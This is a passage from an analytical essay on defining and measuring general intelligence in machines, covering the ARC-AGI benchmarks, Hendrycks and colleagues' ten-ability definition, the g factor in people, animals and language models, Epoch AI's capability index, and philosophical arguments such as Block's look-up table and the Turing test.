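- some objects are agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently;
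- small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted;
- space has a basic geometry of distance, direction, inside and outside.

According to Chollet, other species, particularly non-human primates, largely share these assumptions. He reasons that evolution writes information into genes very slowly, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a long time, so humans can't have acquired much innate knowledge that is unique to them. If he is right, a chimpanzee that fails a puzzle based on core knowledge doesn't fail because it lacks the innate assumptions.

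The list still favours creatures that live among solid objects and can see them. Chollet also admits that psychologists haven't settled exactly what humans know from birth. Programmers can still give a machine something like that inborn knowledge. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with built-in core-knowledge pattern-matchers and no neural network. The program solved 13.33 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second of the tests that grew out of Chollet's paper.

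### From puzzles to games

Chollet published his definition in 2019 along with the first of these tests, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has about three pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a line so that it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker has three attempts to draw the answer for a new grid. Chollet made a thousand puzzles and kept 200 of them private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

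ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but more complicated rules. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people need about five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for one from the first set. ARC Prize (2025) gave the best contest score that year as 24 per cent, and the best verified score for a commercial model as 37.6 per cent. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the contest winner a year later, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent.

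Keeping puzzles private prevents developers from training on the answers, but not from training on the same kind of puzzle. A model can invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and learn from its own successful reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that something like this has happened with both tests, deliberately or not. When the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle as a grid of numbers, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt didn't mention them.

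ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The games avoid letters, numerals and conventions such as green for "go". Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take. Ten members of the public tried each game. The baseline for a level, h, is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A system that takes *a* actions scores (h/a)² on that level, with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Unfinished levels score nothing. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first contributes 1/15 of the total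 and the last 5/15.

The human baseline can determine which of two machines scores higher. Suppose system A completes two equally weighted levels in 10 and 40 actions, and system B takes 20 on each. If people need 10 actions on both levels, A scores 53 per cent and B scores 25. If the baseline came from another species that needed 5 actions on the first level and 20 on the second, A would score 25 per cent and B 53.

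### From half a per cent to a hundred

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50 per cent, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 at 0.20 and xAI's Grok 4.20 at 0.10. A system that matched people on the first level of every five-level game and then got stuck would have scored 6.7 per cent. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score by July was GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78 per cent.

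Later that month, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the test setup was holding its model back. One setting retained the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other condensed its history when it grew long. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

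ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives the model's best score as 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that used OpenAI's own memory features. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent in November, but only with an adapter.

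A harness is the software that manages a model's memory and tools. On the standard setup, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. With the adapter, which preserves the model's train of thought, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning setting, even with reasoning turned off. Memory therefore seems to explain most of the gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to doubt the higher score, but human players keep their train of thought without any help.

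A harness designed around particular games is more suspect. One such harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in one game and left it at 0 in another. ARC Prize reports the standard and adapter results separately because it thinks they measure different things. It expects a future AGI to succeed on the standard setup too.

### What a near-perfect score shows

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the previous year's contest, describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the ARC-AGI-3 games because it accepted a game only if at least two of its ten testers finished it, and sent the others back to their designers. A typical tester would have scored less than 100 per cent, because many didn't finish and the baseline leaves out anyone who failed the level.

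This selection also excluded games that machines can learn and people can't, so the low scores of March 2026 didn't show that machines were worse learners across all possible games. The format may also have added to the difficulty for models, which receive a grid of numbers where people see a picture. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance on the test depends on perception, not planning. The foundation disagrees, because models can solve some games through the same interface when given the right hand-built strategy.

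Astra's success is more impressive because its designers did not choose the games and the selection favoured people. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra is ahead of the median player on all of those levels, so the comparison there doesn't depend on how they are weighted. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after machines could finish the games.

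Fewer actions don't necessarily mean less prior knowledge, though. Chollet's formula divides by priors plus experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only moves made in the game, not thinking or anything the model learned beforehand. In 2019 Chollet wrote that a test shouldn't be used to benchmark systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes, and a large language model knows far more than the four parts of core knowledge. One can reply that P includes only knowledge relevant to the solution, and that the foundation tries to make its private games unlike both existing games and its own public ones. But nobody has measured how much of a model's training is still useful in the private games.

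Developers can contribute a great deal to a contest entry's score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The system tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of action, and records in files which guesses it has confirmed or ruled out. Frieder attributes its success to many choices in design and training, with no single decisive component, so by Chollet's reasoning some of the intelligence behind the score is Frieder's.

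A near-perfect score is therefore strong evidence that a system can work out unfamiliar games of a kind that people can also work out. It is weaker evidence of efficiency in Chollet's full sense, and little evidence about tasks that people can't learn. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. In 2019 Chollet called his hopes for the first test "highly speculative" and compared them to the psychologist Allen Newell's hope, in 1973, that progress in chess would bring broader abilities.

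Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation and reviewed its post on Astra before publication. The post describes Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that it is AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition takes both the tasks and the required level from humans, whereas the 2019 formula left both open. In the spring, the foundation had written in its paper on ARC-AGI-3, the test Chollet designed, that highly efficient adaptation leading to paradigm-shifting innovation was "still well outside our reach".

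The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself repeatedly. A human baseline for either may be hard to find, since few members of the public could produce a major innovation in a 90-minute session.

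## Human ability tests as the measure of general intelligence

Chollet's tests focus on one ability, learning something new. Psychologists who measure human intelligence test many abilities, including memory, vocabulary and speed. *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published with 32 co-authors in October 2025, applies this approach to machines. It defines AGI as an AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means breadth of skill and proficiency means depth.

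### Ten abilities from a century of testing

The definition builds on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The model came from statistical studies of which test scores correlate. For example, people who are good at one kind of reasoning puzzle tend to be good at other kinds, so psychologists group these narrow abilities under a broad ability called fluid reasoning. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes three levels, with more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and a single general factor, *g*, at the top. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow the model, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025).

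Hendrycks and his co-authors adapt the middle level. They leave out touch and motor skills because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs, and divide the rest into ten areas worth 10 per cent each.

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the big five personality traits | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
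| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the next day how a story ended | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way out of a maze | 0% | 4% |
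| Auditory processing | Judge which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 beats GPT-4 in seven of the ten areas and equals it in the other three, so it ranks higher under any sensible task weighting, but the totals depend heavily on the weighting. Hendrycks and his co-authors chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90 per cent and still have a kind of amnesia. For this reason, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* compares models under several averaging rules. Multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root, for example, would give both models a score of zero, because neither can store long-term memories.

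These scores are out of date. In October 2025 the authors thought a score of 100 per cent was unlikely within a year, and that year has passed. The website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 figures in November.

### Why humans are the template

Hendrycks and his co-authors model their definition on people because humans are "the only existing example of general intelligence". That is a good reason to study humans, but it doesn't show that a definition should include whatever humans can do. Their practical reason is more convincing. Psychologists designed their tests to isolate particular abilities, so the tests can expose a weakness that a system makes up for on larger tasks.

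The paper calls such compensation a "capability contortion". For example, developers make up for a language model's lack of lasting memory with a very long context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. They make up for its unreliable recall with web searches. The paper objects that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on tasks where information builds up over weeks.

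This is a fair objection to workarounds that fail. If one succeeded, though, it is hard to see why the system should get less credit than a person who keeps a diary. A rule against workarounds would favour minds organised like ours, so the definition of intelligence itself would depend on humans, as well as the choice of tasks and the required level.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, praises this one for specifying its human standard precisely. It adds that the definition leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough. A system might pass every test but never start anything on its own.

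### A test that early humans would fail

In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, Thomas (2025) considers it certain that early members of our species had general intelligence and probable that some of our extinct relatives did. He concludes that a definition of AGI must not refer to the tasks that humans do today.

Many of the tests in the ten areas are tasks of that kind. A woman who lived 40,000 years ago couldn't read, so she would lose all 10 points for reading and writing, and another 2 for reading and writing speed. She would also lose the 8 of the 10 general knowledge points that cover science, social science, history and culture. If she scored zero in mathematics too, which runs from arithmetic to calculus, her total could be at most 70 per cent.

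One reply is that the definition specifies what an AI has to match, not what every general intelligence must be able to do. A full score would then be sufficient for general intelligence without being necessary, like passing Turing's test. But Hendrycks and his co-authors also treat how far a system falls short of 100 per cent as a measure of how far it is from AGI. If a full score isn't necessary for general intelligence, a low score doesn't show how far a system is from having it.

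Another reply is that the woman could have learned to read and calculate if somebody had taught her. She probably could have, and this is a large part of why we credit her with general intelligence. But on this view her intelligence is her ability to learn, while a spelling test mostly measures schooling.

Removing the school subjects would leave reasoning, memory, perception and speed, but it wouldn't solve the problem. A well-educated adult who has been deaf from birth would lose most of the points for auditory processing, yet nobody would doubt her general intelligence. The paper acknowledges that its examples are specific to English and to particular cultures, and it suggests adapting the tests. This would make the standard fairer to more people, but it would still be a human standard.

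Thomas defines general intelligence as the capacity for "unbounded creation and improvement of explanatory knowledge". Explanatory knowledge accounts for what we observe by proposing mechanisms we don't observe, and a thinker arrives at it by guessing, criticising and correcting errors. This definition doesn't mention humans, and a prehistoric person could satisfy it. But it is much harder to apply than a set of tests, because no finite series of successes could prove that a capacity is unbounded. Thomas accepts that no test can be definitive.

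### How to extract *g*

The top level of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, *g*, may offer a way to define general intelligence without reference to human cognition, because psychologists calculate it from correlations between test scores, and the calculation doesn't mention any species. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) puts the average correlation between tests at about 0.45 to 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

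To extract *g*, researchers give the same tests to many individuals and calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. They then find the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between individuals. An individual's score on this sum estimates their *g*.

Suppose four tests each have a correlation of 0.5 with every other test. If each test contributes one unit of variance, there are four units in total. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. In this example, that sum weights the tests equally and captures 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 units, or 62.5 per cent. If the tests were unrelated, no weighted sum could capture more than one unit, or 25 per cent. Factor analysis, a related method, leaves out variation that is peculiar to a single test, and would give 50 per cent for the correlated tests. Gignac and Szodorai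 report that the general factor usually accounts for 35 to 50 per cent of the variance in real IQ tests.

This percentage describes how people differ from one another, not a mechanism in anybody's mind, and nobody could discover *g* by studying one person. If everyone had the same abilities, test scores wouldn't vary and there would be no *g*, but people could be just as intelligent as they are now.

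A strong general factor doesn't require general abilities either. If a hundred pocket calculators that differed only in speed took one-minute tests of addition, multiplication and division, the faster ones would do better on all three. A single factor would explain almost all the variation in scores, even though none of the calculators can do anything except arithmetic. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* therefore treats *g* as a feature of a population sample and proposes a separate measure of an individual agent's generality.

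Gignac and Szodorai build this feature into their definition. They define artificial general intelligence as the variance that AI systems' scores share across many kinds of task. We would expect to find it among weak systems as well as strong ones, so it isn't a level that a system can reach. Their definition needs no human standard, but it doesn't settle whether a particular machine has general intelligence, which is what most people are asking.

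### *g* in animals and language models

Animal studies confirm that *g* doesn't depend on human levels of ability. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reviews experiments in which mice took five tests of learning. The first factor accounted for 38 to 43 per cent of the variance, much as it does in people. Most bird species that researchers have tested gave similar results. Song sparrows were an exception, with two factors instead of one.

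Animals' test scores may correlate for different reasons from ours. According to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, animals may rely more on learned associations in such tests, while humans are more likely to look for rules. If every task in a set depends on learning by association, scores will correlate even if the animals have no broader ability. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, gives a range of 30 to 60 per cent for animal *g* and notes that the choice of tasks can change the estimate. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* describes the common factor it found in dogs as only a statistical construct until other evidence supports it.

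Researchers have also applied these methods to language models, using benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in place of IQ tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) covered 29 models and 27 tasks. Scores correlated at 0.56 on average, but the analysis produced three related factors, for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Later studies found a single dominant factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, it accounted for 66 per cent of the variance among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it accounted for 75 per cent among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

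Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even higher figure of 90 per cent, though for only 19 models and five benchmarks. These percentages mean that language models differ from one another mainly along one dimension, not that they are more general than people. Part of that dimension is age, because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the figure fell to 77 per cent. Models also learn from much of the same text, which could make their scores rise together without any shared ability to reason.

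The general factor may be weakening as developers build models for different purposes. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models released after step-by-step reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend.

### A single scale for AI models

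The research group Epoch AI uses these correlations to place AI models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, which allows comparisons between two models too far apart for any single benchmark to distinguish both from their contemporaries.

Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark as:

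Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. For example, the ARC-AGI puzzles and a benchmark called WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model with a capability of 140 should score 25 per cent on ARC-AGI and 39 per cent on WeirdML. At a capability of 150, the expected scores are 72 and 59 per cent, so the order reverses.

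Epoch AI estimates the difficulties, slopes and capabilities together, using only the models' benchmark scores. Because many models have taken some of the same tests, it can also compare models that have no tests in common. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason step by step.

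The formula contains no human level, and a machine's score could keep rising after it had surpassed everybody. This makes the index less dependent on humans than the ten-area test, where the score stops at 100 per cent. But people still choose the tasks. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the group looks for benchmarks that are diverse, widely used, economically valuable and not yet too easy. A specialised model can get a low score even if it is excellent in its own field.

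The size of each point on the index also depends on the statistical model. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The index is therefore better evidence of which AI model is more capable than of how much more capable it is.

### What the general factor measures

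Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first principal component of scores on a large collection of benchmarks accounts for about half the variance. A much weaker second component mostly distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which did well at operating computers but less well at vision and advanced mathematics. The post offers two possible explanations for the first component. A single underlying ability may improve performance on every task, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all.

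Benchmark scores would be roughly the same in both cases. The post treats the second component as slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic's investment in coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics.

Psychologists have a similar dispute about human intelligence. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, distinguish *g* as a statistical summary from *g* as a mechanism in the brain. They accept that the summary is reliable. But attempts to identify the mechanism with processing speed, working memory or brain size have produced correlations that are often weak or hard to replicate.

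The correlations may not need a common cause. In the mutualist model, which Serpico and Frixione discuss, mental abilities help one another develop. A child with a good memory might learn more words, read more as a result, and so get more practice at reasoning. Her scores would all be high even though no single mechanism produced them. Serpico and Frixione conclude that AI researchers can't safely rely on *g* as a guide to building general intelligence.

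Defenders of *g* can reply that a summary may be useful even if nobody knows what causes it, and supporters of the mutualist model agree. Gignac and Szodorai add that AI makes new experiments possible. For example, researchers could change a system's processing speed and see whether the correlations between its abilities change, which might eventually reveal a mechanism in machines. Until then, *g* summarises test scores but can't explain what makes a system intelligent.

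### Achievement or intelligence?

A high score may also reflect practice. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, but Gignac and Szodorai describe a student who reached 106 after about 600 hours of training. Such gains are usually very narrow. In another experiment, people who practised with digits didn't get better at remembering letters. Gignac and Szodorai therefore count success as intelligence only when the task is new to the person or system. They concluded in 2024 that the evidence from AI systems pointed to "artificial achievement" more than to intelligence, because developers often train these systems on material similar to the tests.

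That conclusion needs updating because GPT-6 Astra achieved near-perfect results on the private ARC-AGI-3 games, which developers couldn't rehearse directly. The line between achievement and intelligence isn't sharp in people either. Gignac and Szodorai illustrate how an intelligence test should be scored with a vocabulary question about the word "ambiguous", but nobody can answer it without having learned the word.

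Their objection still applies to a factor calculated from public benchmarks, because developers can train for many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index may overestimate some models for this reason. *A Definition of AGI* recommends rephrasing questions or replacing them with similar ones. This would catch memorised answers but not extensive training on the same kind of question.

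### Whose tests, and whose scale?

A factor can only reflect abilities that the tests measure. None of the 27 tasks in the 2023 study directly measured memory span, and Gignac and Szodorai suggest this may be why no memory factor appeared. Adding more tests of one kind can also shift the general factor towards that kind of ability.

Krakauer notes that when psychologists independently constructed different sets of tests for people, the resulting *g* factors correlated at more than 0.95. The choice of tests therefore seems to matter little, as long as they are varied. But humans designed all of those tests for other humans, so we can't infer from this correlation what would happen if half the tests involved hunting by echo or finding patterns in a million columns of numbers.

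Epoch AI proposes giving AI models an unusual test and seeing whether their scores follow the general factor. It says this is difficult because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual for it.

Even a perfect set of tests wouldn't automatically put people and machines on one scale. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that this kind of statistical model estimates ability relative to a particular population, so estimates from two populations aren't properly comparable, even when both took the same tests. A single difficulty value can't describe a test that is easy for one group and hard for the other. In March 2026, for example, members of the public could finish ARC-AGI-3 games that every leading model failed, while the same models could answer science questions that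 most people would get wrong.

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and claims that the general factor in language models has nothing in common with human *g*. It attributes the factor in models to their training data, architecture and prompts, and to how they divide up text. The paper presents this as a theorem but lists these causes without proving that there are no others. Its evidence includes the full marks that eight models all got on a 50-question knowledge test, which show only that the test was too easy to separate them.

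Even the weaker point about populations limits what the index can establish. A score of 150 ranks GPT-5 among AI models, but it doesn't determine whether GPT-5 is more intelligent than the people who use it. Ranking it above those people would require either showing that it outperforms them on every relevant ability or deciding how much each ability counts. Some researchers deny that any such weighting could produce a meaningful single score.

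## The 2026 claim that AI already has general intelligence

In a commentary in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen considered whether machines have general intelligence. They concluded, without calculating a score, that AI already has human-level intelligence.

### The argument

Chen and his co-authors start from an informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". In a passage that the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) quotes at length in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, they add that such a system needs breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They use clear examples to show how much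 is enough, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. They set aside the view that nobody has general intelligence, humans included.

When we judge whether another person understands something, we don't look inside their head. We go by what they say and which problems they can solve, and no single test is decisive. Chen and his co-authors want us to treat machines the same way. Erika Johnson, who wrote about the commentary for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence:

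- basic literacy and adequate conversation;
- gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning;
- revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans ever make.

Language models had reached the first two levels by February. We credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, so Chen and his co-authors think we should credit the models with it too.

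Chen and his co-authors also answer several objections. One is that language models have no body, to which they reply that we would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't diminish his intelligence. Another is that models don't set their own goals, to which they reply that the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked, would count as intelligent. Other critics point out that children learn from far fewer examples. Chen and his co-authors answer that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays just as well as someone who took one.

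### Which human tasks?

In the discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Story objected that the commentary defines AGI by what humans can do and then accuses critics of "anthropocentric bias" when they ask for human abilities that involve a body. He wrote that a disembodied alien might well be intelligent but wouldn't have AGI as the commentary defines it.

"Almost all" allows a few exceptions, and Chen and his co-authors could reply that moving one's limbs isn't a cognitive task. But that reply depends on which tasks count as cognitive, and carrying a sofa round a bend in the stairs takes spatial judgement as well as strength. Feser complains that the commentary never defines "cognitive". If it means "requiring intelligence", the definition of general intelligence is circular.

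The passage about breadth and depth is easier to defend because it uses people as an example, not a checklist. An alien could have enough breadth with a different set of abilities. But nobody can say exactly how much breadth is enough, and Chen and his co-authors accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. A system that is far above or below the threshold in every ability is still easy to classify. Language models are further ahead of people in some abilities than in others and have been behind in a few, such as lasting memory, so whether they qualify depends on how much each ability counts.

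### Goals and learning

Another commenter, Will Conner, suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. He found the reply about the Oracle far too hasty. An unnamed contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) argued for Conner's condition on the grounds that nobody has specified the task in an open-ended situation, so a system has to work out what is worth doing. If it can't, someone else must choose which of its abilities to use, and the general intelligence belongs to that person.

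A possible counterexample to this is a woman who solves any problem people bring her but, since a brain injury, never starts anything herself. Most of us would say she had lost her initiative but not her intelligence. The example supports Chen and his co-authors, though not completely, because she presumably still cares how things turn out, and it isn't clear that a language model does. Another contributor to Leiter Reports regards the models' lack of independent goals as a product decision. Companies don't want their models to develop unpredictable goals, but researchers have built experimental agents that set their own.

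The chess reply is weaker because it works only for someone who already accepts a definition based on tasks. The critics were asking about intelligence, not playing strength. On Chollet's definition, the master who needed only one year is more intelligent, other things being equal, even though the two play equally well. Elisa Freschi argued at Daily Nous that the gap in learning between children and models is so large that they must be doing different things, with children recognising patterns and models relying on the sheer amount of data. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games have since made her claim harder to maintain about what a model can learn after training, but they don't make the training itself less demanding.

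### Block's look-up table

Writing at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked the definition itself, using a table of stored answers much like Chollet's. He argued that a large enough table could handle any typed task, yet nobody would call it intelligent. In his view, intelligence depends on whether a system produces its answers in a way "appropriately similar" to ours.

Ned Block worked out this argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981. He considers the view that a system has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to whatever anybody says to it. He then describes a machine that can do this but, in his view, has no intelligence at all.

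There are only finitely many strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers going through them and keeping every string that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker always makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might imagine what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores all these conversations. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B and C. It can continue for the whole hour, whatever the judge types, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply in advance.

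Block concludes that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and yet only one be intelligent, because they process information differently. He calls this view psychologism, and he denies that it makes human minds the standard. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call Martians unintelligent if they acted as we do but their minds worked differently. Psychologism rules out at least one way of producing behaviour but doesn't require any particular way. A definition of intelligence could therefore include a condition on inner processes without referring to human cognition, although Block admits he can't say what the condition is.

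The most common reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Block himself roughly estimated that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, developed this reply by calculating how long a test such a machine could pass, assuming only the laws of physics, which limit how much information a region of space can store and how fast information can travel. In a blog post about the paper, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he puts the limit at no more than a few seconds.

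Block answers that a claim about what intelligence *is* has to hold in every conceivable case, including physically impossible ones. This is a good answer to anyone who defines intelligence as a capacity for certain behaviour, so it counts against the commentary's opening definition. But Chen and his co-authors also treat behaviour as evidence, and evidence only has to be reliable in the actual world. If no real table could keep up a long conversation, a machine that does so must work in some other way. Chen and his co-authors call intelligence "a functional property", meaning it depends on what a system's processes do and not on what the system is made of. Someone who holds that view can agree with Block that the table isn't intelligent.

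When another commenter pressed Maudlin, he replied that language models prove that an unintelligent system with good outputs can be smaller than the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which was the point in dispute. Block's paper doesn't support the assumption, because he says that a machine with its own means of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though people designed it. When a model solves a problem that nobody has solved before, no programmer thought of the answer in advance.

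Maudlin argues more convincingly that we should consider where behaviour comes from. A quick look is enough to identify an apple in a grocer's shop, but not if we know that somebody has been filling the shop with imitations. Vannacci (2026) makes a similar point in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He argues that we have no explanation other than intelligence for clever human behaviour, but we do for a language model's, because we know that it works by statistically predicting the next piece of text. He would accept that a machine was intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

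That condition is too strict. If neuroscientists one day explain human behaviour completely, we won't conclude that people were never intelligent. We can also know how developers train a model without knowing how the finished model reaches an answer. Bergen says of these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful". Some researchers trace the computations inside models, and a contributor to Leiter Reports cites work suggesting that models can plan several words ahead. Such evidence bears directly on Maudlin's question about how models produce their output.

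Feser thinks no such evidence could help. He defines intelligence, without reference to humans, as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, so a better program can only be a better imitation of intelligence. But brain cells also respond to physical signals, so Feser needs to explain why meaning can arise from a brain and not from a computer. Elsewhere he argues that the human intellect isn't wholly physical, which many philosophers would reject.

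### Turing's test and French's seagulls

The judge in Turing's test talks to a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Johnson reports that in a test in March 2025, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they chose the real people.

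A machine that seems more human than humans has learned what judges expect, which may not be the same as thinking. To show how easily a machine can fool judges, Block describes a program of about 200 lines that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. Anyone who typed "My father is afraid of everybody" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

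Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail his test. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French based an argument on this. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flight, so they track a seagull on one radar screen and a candidate on another, and say that the candidate certainly flies if nobody can tell the two apart. Helicopters, bats and bees all fly but fail this test. French thought that Turing's test was similarly limited to detecting thinking like ours.

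French also described questions that would expose almost any machine. A judge could ask how good "Flugly" would be as a name for a teddy bear, or for a glamorous film star, and compare the answers with those of people polled beforehand. The answers depend on many associations that people form unconsciously, and French believed that only something that had lived a human life would have them. Language models seem to have picked up many of these associations from human writing without having lived at all, so he probably overestimated how much experience a machine would need. His main point doesn't depend on that, since a machine without our associations might still be able to think.

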